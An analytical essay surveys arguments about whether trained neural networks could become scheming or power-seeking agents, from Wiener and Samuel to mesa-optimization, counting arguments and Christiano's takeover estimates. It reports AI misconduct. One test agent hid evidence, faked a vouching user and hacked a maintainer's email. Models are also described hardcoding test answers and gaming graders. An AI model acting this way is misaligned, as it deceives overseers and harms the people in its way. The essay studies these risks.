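Davis leaves open whether training might produce an agent with hidden aims. Two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, tried to show that one prominent reason for expecting this, the counting argument set out in a report by Joe Carlsmith, is worthless. The argument concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape or gain power. Under this argument, an honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer could have almost any goal, because it would behave well to avoid detection. There are therefore "more" schemers than honest models, and training will probably produce a schemer.

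In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) respond to counting arguments with a parody. A network that generalizes must implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions overfit than generalize, so by the same logic, training should produce a network that overfits.

They calculate this for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The training set contained 992 of the pairs, and the number of functions that add all 992 correctly has about 430 million digits. Only one of these functions adds every pair correctly, and the share that adds even half of the remaining pairs correctly is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the network learned to add pairs it had not seen.

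Solutions that fit the training data but fail on new examples are also easy to find. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test examples, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinarily trained network scored 98.5%, although many of the bad networks had similar parameters.

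The experiment supports Belrose and Pope's case against naive counting, but it is a problem for Davis's slogan that "the model is the dataset", because the good and the useless classifiers fit the same training examples.

According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that we should assign every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, illustrates the problem with a classic puzzle about the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. A "random" line has no definite meaning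 until someone specifies how it is chosen, and neither does a "random" goal for an AI.

The main reply to the parody is that the count should be of parameter settings, because training adjusts parameters and many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a model's parameters total 20 bits. If a general rule takes 5 bits to write down, the other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings implement it. If memorizing the examples takes 15 bits, only 5 are free, which leaves 32 settings for all the ways of handling new inputs. Counting settings therefore favours the general rule by about a thousand to one, which fits what networks do.

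Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes, who both work on AI safety, defend this corrected form of the argument about scheming. Byrnes points out that a description of a helpful model has to specify helpfulness, while a description of a schemer can leave the goal blank. Random values can fill the blank, because a schemer gives the right answers during training whatever its goal is.

I think this successfully rebuts the parody, but it assumes that the model can already plan ahead, understand that it is in training and deceive people effectively, which Belrose and Pope would reject. Byrnes openly states this assumption, and agrees that counting gives negligible evidence if scheming of this kind is ruled out for other reasons. So the argument is at most evidence about the goals of a strategic agent once one exists, not about whether training will produce one.

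Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have goals in the required sense. They argue that describing an AI as having a "goal" summarizes its behaviour, which comes from many habits that different situations trigger. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. More search would lead this system to choose plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, rather than to blackmail the administrators. For example, a plan might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

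That would still be bad for the patient, and the example depends on where the score comes from. The hospital's classifier learned from old medical plans, so there is no particular reason a plan that involves hacking would score well. Davis's system takes its score from the actual balance of a bank account, which theft increases. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes looks more like Davis's system.

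Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments can't support a number that low, because refuting an argument for scheming only returns us to what we thought before we heard it. They offer only brief positive evidence against scheming, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change gradually. The post on the circle puzzle takes a more defensible position. It gives counting arguments a little weight and cautions against trusting anyone who claims to predict an AI's motives with any certainty, in either direction.

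### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool, as Holden Karnofsky and Eric Drexler had done in earlier debates. Their reasons concern organizations more than the mathematics of networks. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely. They think the outcome depends on whether people let capable systems acquire power, and that people can avoid doing so without drastic new policies.

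The software company Epic sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the model had partly learned from its data to detect cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

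Narayanan and Kapoor's example of misuse is phishing, in which a criminal writes emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief, because the information needed to do so is in the attacker's own program. They therefore want most of the defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, where an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, by far the most speculative of the risks they consider. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. A robot that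 took "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" too literally might run red lights or steal, but they argue that its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of something important.

This works well for a robot whose faults show up early, but less well for a system that behaves properly until its circumstances change, as the four-point network did between 0 and 3. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle partly by examining a model's internals and partly by using other AI. They also expect agents that pursue a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, whereas Davis's bank account example assumes the opposite.

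Critics have questioned whether slow change means safety. *AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong post, objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, broadly accepted the economic argument but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about slow adoption had never covered misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to change its habits. They said that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences "will be at real risk", and called for investing in protecting them rather than restricting models.

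They have also updated their picture of what AI can do. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) criticized Google for publishing too little about the experiment, but accepted that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This matters for the tool view because human control in the 2025 essay depends on how people choose to use AI. If people hand over long tasks and stop checking, that control weakens even if the networks are no different.

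### Models as cultural technologies

Political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans made a related argument in Science in 2025. They argued that large models are a cultural and social technology that lets people use information others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them mainly as intelligent agents. Writing, print and libraries did this earlier, and markets and bureaucracies do something similar when they condense the affairs of millions of people into prices and official categories. On this view, the important questions are social, such as who gains or loses power when a company can summarize and reuse what everyone else has written.

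This argument applies well to next-token training, which fits the network to a record of human culture. It applies less well to reinforcement learning, because behaviour like that of Prince's robot doesn't have to come from any human record.

Two of the four authors have since become blunter. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) trace the debate about superintelligence to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's, and call it a scandal that this dream "is still alive and shaping debate". That history may explain why certain fears are popular, but whether they are correct depends on what the systems do.

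### What to check, and what would count against the view

Engineers who take this position can replace a vague fear of AI with ordinary questions. Will every input used in training be available when people use the model, and do the test examples come from the places where they will use it? Those questions would have exposed the fault in the sepsis model. Before connecting a fitted function to a search or a reward, an engineer should list the actions that would raise the score, including illegal ones, and check whether anything in the system would penalize them. Narayanan and Kapoor add safeguards from other fields: giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible where possible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

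All of this is good advice even if the tool view is wrong. The disagreement is about how much effort should go into looking for a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. Someone who puts the chance of scheming at 0.1% will put little effort into this, while Narayanan and Kapoor count testing for deception among a developer's normal duties.

What would refute the position is less clear. Davis cites a saying among engineers that if a network surprises you, "you haven't looked at your training data closely enough". This is almost impossible to disprove after the surprise, because text from the internet contains examples of nearly everything, including stories about treacherous robots. In a fair test, engineers would study the data and the objective, then write down what the model will do in a new situation. Strong evidence against the position would be a model that skilfully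 pursued an outcome its developers had neither rewarded nor shown it, and that found another route when they blocked the first. An odd mistake would be weak evidence, since fitted functions often go wrong far from their data.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They do not count experiments in which the person persuaded has little to lose, such as one where the most anyone gave up was a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI.

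The two are now trying to measure how close that is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note rapid progress on research tasks whose results are easy to verify, and think the gap between these tasks and open-ended research is growing. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

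## The argument that a fitted function can be an agent

Davis conceded that a function can implement an agent, and the people who take that possibility most seriously also agree that a neural network is a fitted function. But calling it a function specifies only which output goes with which input, and leaves open what computation produces the output.

Two route planners for the same city can give identical answers but work differently. One stores the best route between every pair of addresses, and the other searches the street map each time. If a bridge closes and both programs receive the new map, the first still gives the stored route across the bridge, while the second finds a way round it. Training compares outputs with examples, and examples from the original map would not distinguish the two programs. If planning helps to lower the loss, training may produce a function that plans.

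### Why training might produce a planner

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worked this argument out in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. A system can behave usefully without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle, but the only search took place when somebody designed the cap.

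Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters with a low loss. Most of the networks it produces are probably more like a bottle cap, which was designed to keep water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything itself. If a network does run a search of its own, then both the training procedure and the network are optimizers, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the network a "mesa-optimizer".

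Gradient descent could get good behaviour in two ways. It could tune ready-made rules for each kind of situation, or it could build a general search that works out what to do on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a simple formula. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and that training has P units of optimization to spend. (One unit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half.) A search that supplies x units in every situation costs f(x) to build, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N kinds. Each situation then gets:

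(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 units of optimization power (P), and each unit of search it builds into the model uses 100 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, putting all of P into separate rules gives each kind 100 units, while putting it all into search gives each kind 10, because the same search works for every kind. With 1,000 kinds, rules give each kind only 1 unit, while search still gives 10. Search therefore becomes more attractive as the environment becomes more varied.

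They call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that a rule tuned for one situation never helps in another. Networks constantly reuse what they learn, as the Atari networks did when they gave similar values to similar states. Search therefore has less of an advantage in practice than the formula implies.

The paper's next reason is that a general procedure for searching mazes can be written down in less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours functions with short descriptions, it might produce the search procedure even when the data contain just one maze. Another reason applies directly to language models. People plan, so a network that predicts what they write may need some way to reason about planning, and it could use the same mechanism to make its own plans.

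Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce a learned optimizer. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure unless half-built versions already improve the score. A limit on computing time favours stored rules, and if engineers supply the search themselves, as they did in AlphaGo, the network has less need to learn one. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues judged that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. They add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

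### Why its aim might differ from the loss

Hubinger and colleagues use "base objective" to mean the loss or reward that a model is trained on. Training selects parameters by how well the resulting behaviour scores on the base objective. The score doesn't depend directly on the objective that a learned optimizer uses internally, so any internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

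Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things do equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the second agent may navigate skilfully to a red object. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization: a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Unlike the four-point network, which was simply wrong at x = 10, this agent is still good at navigating mazes.

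More varied doors would fix that problem. The problem in the paper's lamp example is harder to fix. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An engineer who studied the records could see from the delay that the reward follows the light and not the button press. But an agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants light would both press as often as they could, so they would score equally in training. An engineer who followed Davis's advice to look closely at the training data would therefore learn what the designers rewarded, but not what the agent had come to want.

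A substitute aim can also require less computation. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on genes, yet a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. A child who cared only about descendants would have to work out that an injured toe might slightly reduce the chance of having any twenty years later.

Yudkowsky puts much more weight on evolution. *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 list on which Davis commented, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about AI. In it, Yudkowsky treats human evolution as the only known case of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people went on to invent contraception.

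Yudkowsky also gives a reason why skills should survive a change of circumstances better than aims do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, which raise the loss. But a system with the wrong aim may behave well in every training case, so there is no error for training to correct.

This asymmetry is a serious point, but the evolutionary evidence for it is thin. Evolution is a single case, and it could shape brains only indirectly, through DNA, whereas gradient descent adjusts each of a network's parameters directly. Hubinger and colleagues mention this difference and offer evolution only as an "evocative analogy". Yudkowsky anticipates the objection and replies that people who make it are dismissing the one example we have. Even if we accept the example, it shows that training a network on a loss does not guarantee that minimizing the loss becomes the network's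 goal. Yudkowsky's conclusion that current methods are close to certain to end in disaster is a much stronger claim.

### Whether the dispute rests on a type error

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, agrees that training does not install the reward as a goal, but thinks it was a mistake to expect it to. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that a reward makes the computations that led to an action more or less likely to happen again, and does not describe what an agent should want. In the policy gradient formula, the reward only multiplies the update.

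Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later finds out about the button, it will never have acted in order to get the button pressed. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about pressing, and less trash would end up in the bin.

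*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the opposite belief, that a trained model will act to optimize its training objective, the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It describes the assumption as common but disputes it, arguing that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization always keep a model from satisfying its objective perfectly.

Others think Turner overstated the case. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asked for proofs either way. Turner's essay deals mainly with policy gradient methods, and a footnote suggests that the answer for other methods probably depends on how much a system relies on search while it runs, which brings the question back to learned optimizers.

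Turner has also withdrawn one of the essay's arguments, which relied on the assumption that a system early in reinforcement learning would know nothing about reward and so would have no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. But a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts. In a later post, Turner rates reward-seeking as more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes it from a kind of cheating that language models often do, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. A model can cheat this way without caring about the reward signal itself.

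A commenter on Davis's essay noticed that Davis and Turner were making a similar objection. Both hold that a loss and a goal are different types of thing, so it is a mistake to complain that training failed to turn one into the other. Gallagher makes the same point with a joke about wheels made of little cars.

The commenter found this objection somewhat persuasive but overstated. A loss function scores every way a network could behave on the training data, and in this respect it is like a goal. If training were perfect, the network would behave on those inputs as though it wanted a low loss, whatever was happening inside it. But even perfect training would not determine its behaviour on other inputs, just as the four points did not determine the ten-unit network's output at x = 10.

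The commenter added that a network that truly pursued a low loss on its training data would probably not cause a catastrophe, because it would not be planning for any world beyond that data. But people want a model to act appropriately in new situations, and the loss does not specify what that means. This seems the best answer to Davis's question about why anyone would want a copy of the loss inside the network. The copy would have been of little use, but Yudkowsky's observation still matters because it rules out one simple hope about what happens on new inputs.

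Other commenters objected to the name "function approximator". One proposed "approximative function calculators", as a reminder that some process has to turn the inputs into outputs. Looking ahead is so useful in chess that it would be surprising if a calculator that beat professionals didn't do it in some form. Gwern objected to the word "just" and its equivalents, because programs are data too, so a point in a suitable space can represent an optimization algorithm. Gwern mocked the reasoning that an AGI must be harmless because it is only a number under the right encoding. Davis answered that the essay was for people who had read a great deal about the future of humanity but no textbook on deep learning.

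### Why many different goals might lead to the same conflict

The argument that even an agent that wants red objects might become a threat to humanity depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying in operation. Yudkowsky summarizes the thesis as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

Turner and colleagues formalised the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a much simplified version, an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and 18 of them put one of those three first. Three quarters of the possible goals therefore give the agent a reason to stay on, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. If staying on kept 99 outcomes open, the share would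 be 99%.

The same reasoning complicates Turner's story about the robot. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the criticism of counting arguments, as saying that an AI with no interest in reward would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values.

The main criticism is that the thesis assumes the kind of agent whose existence is in dispute. It describes systems that rank final outcomes and choose whatever leads to the best one. Turner, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), called this an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a powerful AI. An agent may instead follow rules about how it acts, or have only short-term goals. A robot whose goal is to put coffee on a desk by nine o'clock has some reason to avoid being switched off before nine, but hardly any reason to acquire large amounts of resources.

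The calculation also treats all rankings as equally likely, as the counting arguments about scheming did, but training does not pick goals at random. If it reliably produced agents that put obeying a request to shut down above everything else, the other 18 rankings would be irrelevant.

Yudkowsky replies that building an agent that accepts being switched off is harder than it sounds. MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to cause it, and found none. That is some evidence for his view, but nobody has written down a formula for recognizing cats either, and trained networks recognize them. It is harder to tell whether a trained willingness to be shut down would survive in situations very unlike the training examples. Instrumental convergence explains why this would matter so much for a capable agent with open-ended aims, but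 it does not make such an agent any more likely.

### Training for high scores

Learned optimizers were largely hypothetical in 2019. Developers now deliberately train language models to act as agents, and the argument has changed as a result. Its most prominent recent version comes from Paul Christiano, who at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

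Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover as a situation in which "there are AI systems pursuing goals", those systems are in charge, and people who want to stop them cannot. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

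According to the summary in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, distrust current training because it rewards a model for scoring high on a task, which is not the same as teaching it to help people. They also say that more complex models are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude had to complete a difficult challenge. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in the way, it hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

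This argument assumes less than the one from 2019. It doesn't require an explicit objective in the network, or even a search in the strict sense. If the score depends on results, training strengthens whatever gets results, including deception that the graders miss. The example strongly supports part of this argument, since the agent found another route when a person blocked the first. It is weaker evidence of a hidden aim, because the agent was still trying to complete the challenge its testers had set. Davis's imaginary system with the bank account fails in much the same way, so someone could accept the whole story and still say that the developers had fitted the wrong function.

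Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* blames current misbehaviour mainly on poor grading of tasks that are hard to check, so better grading might fix it. But the paper says it is unclear how much misbehaviour would remain if the incentives in the present training tasks were perfect. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, so his takeover estimate depends heavily on how fast he thinks AI is improving, which can't be worked out from the fact that a neural network is a fitted function.

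### From possible to probable

It is fairly easy to show that a fitted function could be a dangerous agent, because functions can be almost anything. The universal approximation theorem allows for networks that behave deceptively as well as networks that behave well. To show that training will probably produce a dangerous agent, someone has to argue that real tasks reward planning more than a large stock of good habits, that gradient descent can find a planner, that the planner's aims extend beyond its assigned task, and that people will not notice and correct it in time.

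The first two steps look much easier to accept now that developers train models on long tasks and reward them for the results. The third step has the weakest support. The agent in the red door example has the wrong aim, but nothing there makes it care what happens after it leaves the maze. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest making the first step less likely by building many narrow systems that together offer the abilities of a general one.

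Theory cannot yet fill these gaps. A commenter under Davis's essay pointed out that nobody has a definition of simplicity that predicts which functions gradient descent finds in large networks. Theory therefore can't rule out a model that seeks power and causes human extinction, because seeking power could turn out to be the simpler solution. This ignorance undermines Belrose and Pope's reassuring 0.1% estimate as much as Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

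Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say his case never depended on how neural networks work. According to one commenter, he started with what a superintelligence would have to be able to do and reasoned backwards. On this view, anything that can carry out enormous projects in the real world must steer towards outcomes, whether engineers fitted it to data or wrote it by hand. The curve-fitting description is then relevant only to whether neural networks will become that capable. The argument still depends on the claim that such projects require one system with broad aims of its own, which a critic could reject without knowing anything about gradient descent.

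Several of Davis's readers argued that the description is true but settles nothing about risk. One said everybody already knew that networks approximate functions. Another suggested taking an argument that training may produce goal-directed systems and replacing every "neural network" with "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximator". The argument sounds stranger but is just as good as before. The same substitution would also make no difference to reassuring arguments, including Narayanan and Kapoor's, which rest on how organizations adopt technology.

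That position is nearly right. The curve-fitting description removes one poor reason for fear, the idea that a network has drives of its own from the start, and it directs engineers to the data and the objective. It also gives them a reason for caution, because functions that fit the examples perfectly can behave very differently on all other inputs.

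## Disputes over tools and agents since 1960

People were already arguing in 1960 about whether a checkers-playing machine with fitted parameters was a tool. Later disputes concerned office software, route planners and language models. Most of the people involved made forecasts that are now old enough to check.

### Wiener, Samuel and a checkers program

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed two popular beliefs, that a machine can produce only what someone put into it and that it must therefore always stay under its makers' control. People who held these beliefs laughed off any talk of danger. Wiener's main example against them was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM.

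Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), explained how it worked. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. The score was a sum of terms, such as a side's mobility or its control of the centre, and each term had a coefficient c:

score = piece advantage + c₁ × term₁ + c₂ × term₂ + … + c₁₆ × term₁₆

Samuel supplied 38 possible terms. The program used 16 of them at a time and worked out their signs and coefficients itself. After each move, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the terms that had raised it needed more weight.

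For each term the program kept a number C between −1 and 1, which recorded how often the term's sign had agreed with the sign of this error:

new C = old C + (±1 − old C) / N

The program used +1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they did not, and N grew with experience, so each move mattered less over time. If C was 0.5 and N was 16, an agreement raised C to 0.53 and a disagreement lowered it to 0.41. The term with the largest C got the largest coefficient, and the others got coefficients smaller by powers of two. A term with a C of 0.25 got a quarter of the coefficient of a term with 0.6. The program regularly dropped the term with the weakest record and tried another from the list.

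Samuel described the aim of his method as making the score of the current position look like the score several moves later. This is close to the Q-learning that Mnih and colleagues later used for Atari games, though it is not least squares. Wiener understood the method the same way, writing that such a machine searches for the weighting that "would correspond best to won games as opposed to lost" ones. Both men were arguing about a fitted function with sixteen adjustable coefficients at a time, and neither disputed that description.

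After eight to ten hours of playing time, the program could play better than Samuel. Wiener concluded that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but possibly long after it had finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know when to press it.

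His examples were mostly about badly chosen goals. A bottle factory that maximizes production may bankrupt its owner before he learns that nobody is buying the bottles. Designers of a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons would have to train it on war games, because humanity would probably be dead before there were enough real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country. Today an engineer would call this a mistaken objective combined with distribution shift.

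Samuel published a refutation in Science that September. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

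Samuel's program supports him on one point, because he set its goal himself when he fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term. With the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and would have kept improving at it. Samuel in effect called this sign one of the instructions that defined the task.

But Samuel had not put in the coefficients. He had the program learn them because he didn't know the right ones. They were in the machine beforehand only as a theorem is in its axioms, which doesn't help anyone foresee them. Wiener's bottle factory doesn't need a will either, since it does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" allow for a machine that does harm as a means to a goal someone gave it.

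The refutation is more convincing against another part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. But the slaves had interests of their own, and Wiener gave no reason to think a machine would.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". About twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981).

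The same comments discuss a 1952 paper in which Wiener was much calmer. He thought then that machines were too simple, compared with the brain, to be dangerous in their own right. Samuel pointed out that Wiener had not foreseen how fast computers would improve and had mistaken the difficult for the impossible. This was a fair criticism of an argument based on the limits of machines. Samuel's own reassurance depended on machines having no will, so he had no reason to revise it as computers got faster.

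Up to 1981, Samuel was right about the danger, and Wiener had overrated the program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that an improved version, which looked up learned values in tables, still could not outplay masters. In his draft epilogue to the project, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he admitted that even ordinary players found the program's weaknesses and led it into positions where it did "very badly indeed". The learned values were good for the positions that usually came up but poor for those an opponent could steer towards.

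Wiener had set no date, however, so two quiet decades could not prove him wrong. His warning about speed came true in finance. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because faulty software was sending orders faster than the staff could work out what had gone wrong. The fault was an ordinary bug in a conventional program that did not learn, so the case supports Wiener on speed but provides little evidence about learning machines.

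### Shneiderman and Maes on control and responsibility

In the 1990s the dispute moved to personal computers. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. They disagreed about whether the user or the software should do the work and who should answer for mistakes, and nobody mentioned human extinction.

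Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for software that lets people point at things on a screen, see the result at once and undo it. He showed a program that displayed thousands of films as dots and let users narrow them down with sliders. Another display, of 4,700 cases from a juvenile justice department, contained yellow lines that marked groups of young people whom the police had arrested on the same day in drug raids, though the lines had at first looked like a bug. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns that people can see in a tenth of a second.

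Maes defined a software agent as a program that knows its user's interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9, and hold out until near the end of two months. Maes argued that delegation was unavoidable because the web was too large and disorderly to display, new users had no training, and everyone had more and more to keep track of. She would still want a mechanic to repair a car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

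Maes said that most of the successful commercial agents relied on the user's own programming or on machine learning. This weakens Shneiderman's point about the yellow lines, since nobody has to anticipate a pattern that a program can learn from data.

Shneiderman's argument about responsibility, which he considered the central issue, was stronger. His side held that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment", according to a press release for CHI 97, the 1997 conference where the second debate took place. He thought that words such as "intelligent" and "autonomous" mislead designers, who then leave out the displays and controls people need to supervise the software. The same words let the public blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators caused. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why this was a special problem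 for agents when it applied to all software.

A small accident at the second debate illustrated the problem. Maes had suggested that an autofocus camera is a kind of agent. A colleague photographed the event with Shneiderman's camera, and nearly all the pictures were out of focus because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was at the centre of the picture. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself for poor instructions, the colleague as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer. With three parties involved and a simple rule, people could still tell what had gone wrong, but a learned rule would have made this harder.

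By the end, Maes and Shneiderman nearly agreed. Maes said that agents need good direct-manipulation interfaces and that users must be able to bypass the agents. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and accepted adaptive algorithms below the surface, as in a car engine, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. For about 25 years, computing looked much like this compromise. People tapped and swiped on screens they controlled, while learned recommendation systems selected what appeared there.

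Shneiderman's other forecasts have been less accurate. He saw no future for software that behaves like a person, and he regarded conversation in ordinary language as a failed technology. Both views were reasonable given the products of 1997, but chatbots overturned them. Maes was right about delegation, but she had chosen tasks in which a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she expected agents would never be reliably right. Companies now delegate much more than that. When someone asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman answered that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency. Maes said only that she had been working on a different kind of problem.

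### Karnofsky's route planner

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction between tools and agents into the debate about existential risk in 2012. He criticized the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, for assuming that any AGI would be an agent. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique.

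Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can ask for another. He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the calculation to a person, while an agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the harmless second step instead of the dangerous one. He thought that nearly all existing software worked like this or could easily do so, and that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

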